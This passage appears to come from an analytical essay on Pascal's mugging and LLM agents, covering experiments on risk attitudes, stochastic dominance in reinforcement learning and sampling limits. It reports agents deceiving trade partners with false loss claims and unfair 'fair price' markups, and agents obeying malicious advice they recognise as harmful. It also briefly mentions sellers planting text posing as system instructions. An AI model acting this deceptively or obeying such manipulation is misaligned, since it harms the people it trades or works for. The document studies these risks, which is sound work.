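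Another version told the models they had either $100 or $10,000 and left the game unlimited. Thirteen of the 28 models were then classed as bidding all of it or naming an infinite sum, as the theory predicts for an expected-value maximiser. The same models had mostly seemed cautious when the question didn't mention their wealth. Even when Huang and colleagues first asked for the expected value, which is infinite, 23 models still named a finite price in the original game.

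The experiment is a limited guide to how agents would behave. The models answered with a single number, most of them with extended reasoning switched off, and no real money was at stake. The odds were also known with certainty, whereas a mugger's victim has to decide how far to believe the mugger.

Other studies find that models are cautious, but caution of the kind they measure would only raise the attacker's price. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) fitted a standard psychological model of choice to the decisions of several language models. The fit was poor for some of them. Where it was good, the parameter for risk mostly lay between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, the value of a prize grows as its square root. An agent with a credence of p then pays a mugger once p × √a exceeds √c, or

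a > c / p²,

leaving aside any special dislike of losses. For a demand of 5 and a credence of one in a trillion, the attacker has to promise about 5 × 10²⁴ units instead of 5 trillion. That costs him nothing, because a square root has no upper limit.

Underweighting small probabilities has a similar effect. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models in a gambling task underestimated the chance of improbable events more than people did. If a model treats one in a trillion as one in a trillion trillion, the attacker can make up the difference by promising more. Only a model that rounds the probability to zero, or whose valuation of payoffs levels off, is safe. Neither study used probabilities close to this small, so the fitted curves may not hold for them.

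Models become more cautious as stakes rise. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of an even gamble from $10 to $10 million, the discount that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash applied to it grew from about 5 to about 15 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's grew from zero to about 8 percent. Nobody has shown whether this continues at the scale of a mugger's promise. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that the wording of a scenario explained much of the variation in how much risk models accepted. This matters for a mugging because the attacker writes the scenario.

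No published experiment appears to have offered an astronomical payoff to a language-model agent that had something to lose. The results above make it likely that some models would calculate the expected value if given the odds. They don't show what probability a model would assign to a stranger's claim to have magic powers, or whether it would do the calculation rather than dismiss the offer as a well-known trick.

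### False promises in trade

In experiments on agents that buy, sell or take advice, the lies are of a believable size. The agent's error is in p, the probability it assigns to the claim, so a different decision rule would help very little.

*Magentic Marketplace* included sellers with fake credentials, invented reviews, alarming claims about their rivals and text posing as system instructions. None of the sellers offered a tiny chance of a vast reward. The buying agents also had trouble when nobody was trying to deceive them. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a good one. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. An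 agent told to maximise utility may therefore be very far from doing so.

Agents also mislead each other without any instruction from an attacker. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), one Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent sold a bag of rice to another. The seller could get $1.29 for it elsewhere but offered it at $1.95, a 51 percent markup, and called this a "fair price". Training agents on the money they made from bargaining made them stronger but less honest bargainers. Training buyer and seller together led to aggressive deals that favoured the seller and left the pair worse off in total than untrained agents. The attacker's training objective therefore matters too, since a seller rewarded only for profit can learn to make false claims without being told to.

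*Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer that valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 25 and then 26. The seller falsely claimed that it would lose money at the buyer's price, and the buyer repeated this as fact in its private reasoning. The seller then turned down 26, so neither side gained anything. In another example, a buyer accepted a price of 55 for something worth 41.4 to it, and a safeguard outside the model blocked the trade. A similar check would also stop a mugger if it counted only what the agent verifiably receives and ignored promises.

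Agents may follow bad advice even when they can tell that it is bad. *Under the Influence* (2026) asked agents to rate advised actions from −1, for working directly against the task, to 1, for advancing it as well as possible. Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54, and the difference was clear for every model and task. But in the main experiment, where nobody asked for ratings, the agents failed to guard against malicious advice, apparently because they trusted the adviser. Better arithmetic would not have helped these agents, because they did not use the arithmetic they could already do. Requiring an estimate before each action might help, though the agent would still have to act on it.

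Stochastic dominance also protects an agent poorly against a lie that is believable enough. If the agent's background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with scale ρ and its credence in the lie is one half, the most the rule can require it to pay is about 0.69 × ρ. For a purchasing agent with a scale of about $10,000 for its uncertainty about the company's other results, that maximum is nearly $7,000.

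### Stochastic dominance in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning already use stochastic dominance, mostly to control risk. One use builds on distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the full distribution of rewards an action might lead to. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained an Atari-playing system that spread its predictions over 51 possible totals between −10 and 10, but still took the action with the highest average. Learning a distribution therefore does not by itself change the decision rule.

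*Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* chose actions by second-order dominance, the version for cautious agents. When p × a exceeds c, this rule doesn't rank paying against refusing if the mugger promises a reward, but it requires paying if the mugger makes a threat that paying would remove. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy 10 trillion units, the agent's credence in the threat is one in a trillion, and paying 5 would remove the danger. Refusing has an expected loss of 10, so every cautious or risk-neutral agent would prefer to lose 5 for certain, and paying therefore dominates in the second order. First-order dominance, without background uncertainty, would have left the agent free to refuse. This is an inference from the definition, and nobody seems to have tested it on a trained system.

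Dominance can also serve as a constraint. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2003), in *Optimization with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, studied problems in which a decision-maker maximises an expected value but accepts only options that dominate a chosen benchmark. For a policy π with total reward G(π) and a benchmark with total reward B, the problem is to

maximise E[G(π)]

subject to E[max(0, t − G(π))] ≤ E[max(0, t − B)] for every target t.

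The second line is the shortfall test for second-order dominance.

This constraint is much stricter than a rule that only forbids dominated options. If refusing is the benchmark, the constraint forbids paying a mugger, no matter what he promises, because paying never second-order dominates refusing. It also forbids every other gamble with a possible loss, even a very favourable one. If the totals include wide, heavy-tailed background uncertainty, the constraint allows at least the payments that first-order dominance would require, and the agent makes them if they raise the expected value. The constraint doesn't protect against the threat just described, because paying passes the test and has the higher expected value. Designers must also choose the benchmark, which raises the same difficulty as choosing a default that an attacker can't redefine.

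Other researchers use stochastic dominance to train and compare language models. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, trained models so that the distribution of scores for preferred answers would have first-order dominance over the distribution for rejected ones. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, used dominance tests to decide whether one model scores better than another over many prompts, accounting for the risk of very bad answers.

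In both cases, the distributions describe how good a model's answers are, not the payoffs of options someone offers it. A model trained this way could still calculate p × a when a stranger makes it an offer, and a system trained on average reward doesn't have to calculate anything.

Tarsney and *Beyond Expectations* also have different aims. Tarsney values dominance partly because it leaves some options unranked. This is an obstacle for engineers, since training requires a way to tell which of two candidates is better. *Beyond Expectations* therefore extends dominance to compare any pair of distributions. This makes it usable as a training objective, but removes the permission to refuse that made the rule attractive against a mugger.

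### What samples leave out

These methods usually estimate distributions from samples, and samples give almost no information about an event with a probability of one in a trillion. A system that simulates a billion offers has about a 0.1 percent chance of meeting an honest mugger. It would need about 3 trillion offers for a 95 percent chance, which would take about 95 years at a thousand offers a second.

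In almost every set of samples, paying always yields −5 and refusing always yields 0, so refusing dominates and a system that applies the dominance rule to its samples will refuse. This may be the most common protection that trained systems have, but it doesn't depend on the dominance rule, because a system that compared average rewards from the same samples would also refuse. Both systems would also ignore a real one-in-a-trillion risk of disaster, and a system with only 10,000 samples would probably miss a one-in-a-million risk.

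If an honest mugger does turn up in a billion samples, the system instead estimates p at one in a billion, which is a thousand times too high. The estimated average reward from paying rises in proportion, while the dominance comparison, without a background, only becomes undecided.

The way a system stores a distribution can leave out rare events, even when the system has unlimited data. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) represents the rewards of each action by 200 percentiles, the highest being the 99.75th. A one-in-a-trillion reward lies far above that point, so its size has no effect on the stored values. Such a system in effect trims the top of the distribution, although it was not designed as a defence against Pascal's mugging.

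Because samples are noisy, practical tests often use approximate dominance, which can make an agent vulnerable to the mugging again. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, proposed ignoring violations of dominance that are small compared with the total difference between two options. They measured both as areas between the curves that show the chance of reaching each payoff. In a mugging with credence p, promised payoff a and demand c, the area in favour of paying is p × (a − c), and the area against it is (1 − p) × c. The second area's share of the total shrinks towards zero as the promise grows, so the result depends on the product of p and a, which exact dominance ignores. With a demand of 5, a credence of one in a trillion and a tolerance of 5 percent, paying "almost" dominates refusing once the stranger promises about 95 trillion units.

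To apply exact dominance to such an offer, an agent has to estimate p by reasoning about the stranger instead of from samples, and language models may not be able to express credences precisely enough. If the purchasing agent with $10,000 of background uncertainty correctly gives a promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the rule can make it pay at most about a millionth of a cent. If the model rounds "almost impossible" up to 0.1 percent, the limit rises to $10, while an expected-value maximiser that rounded the same way would have no limit.
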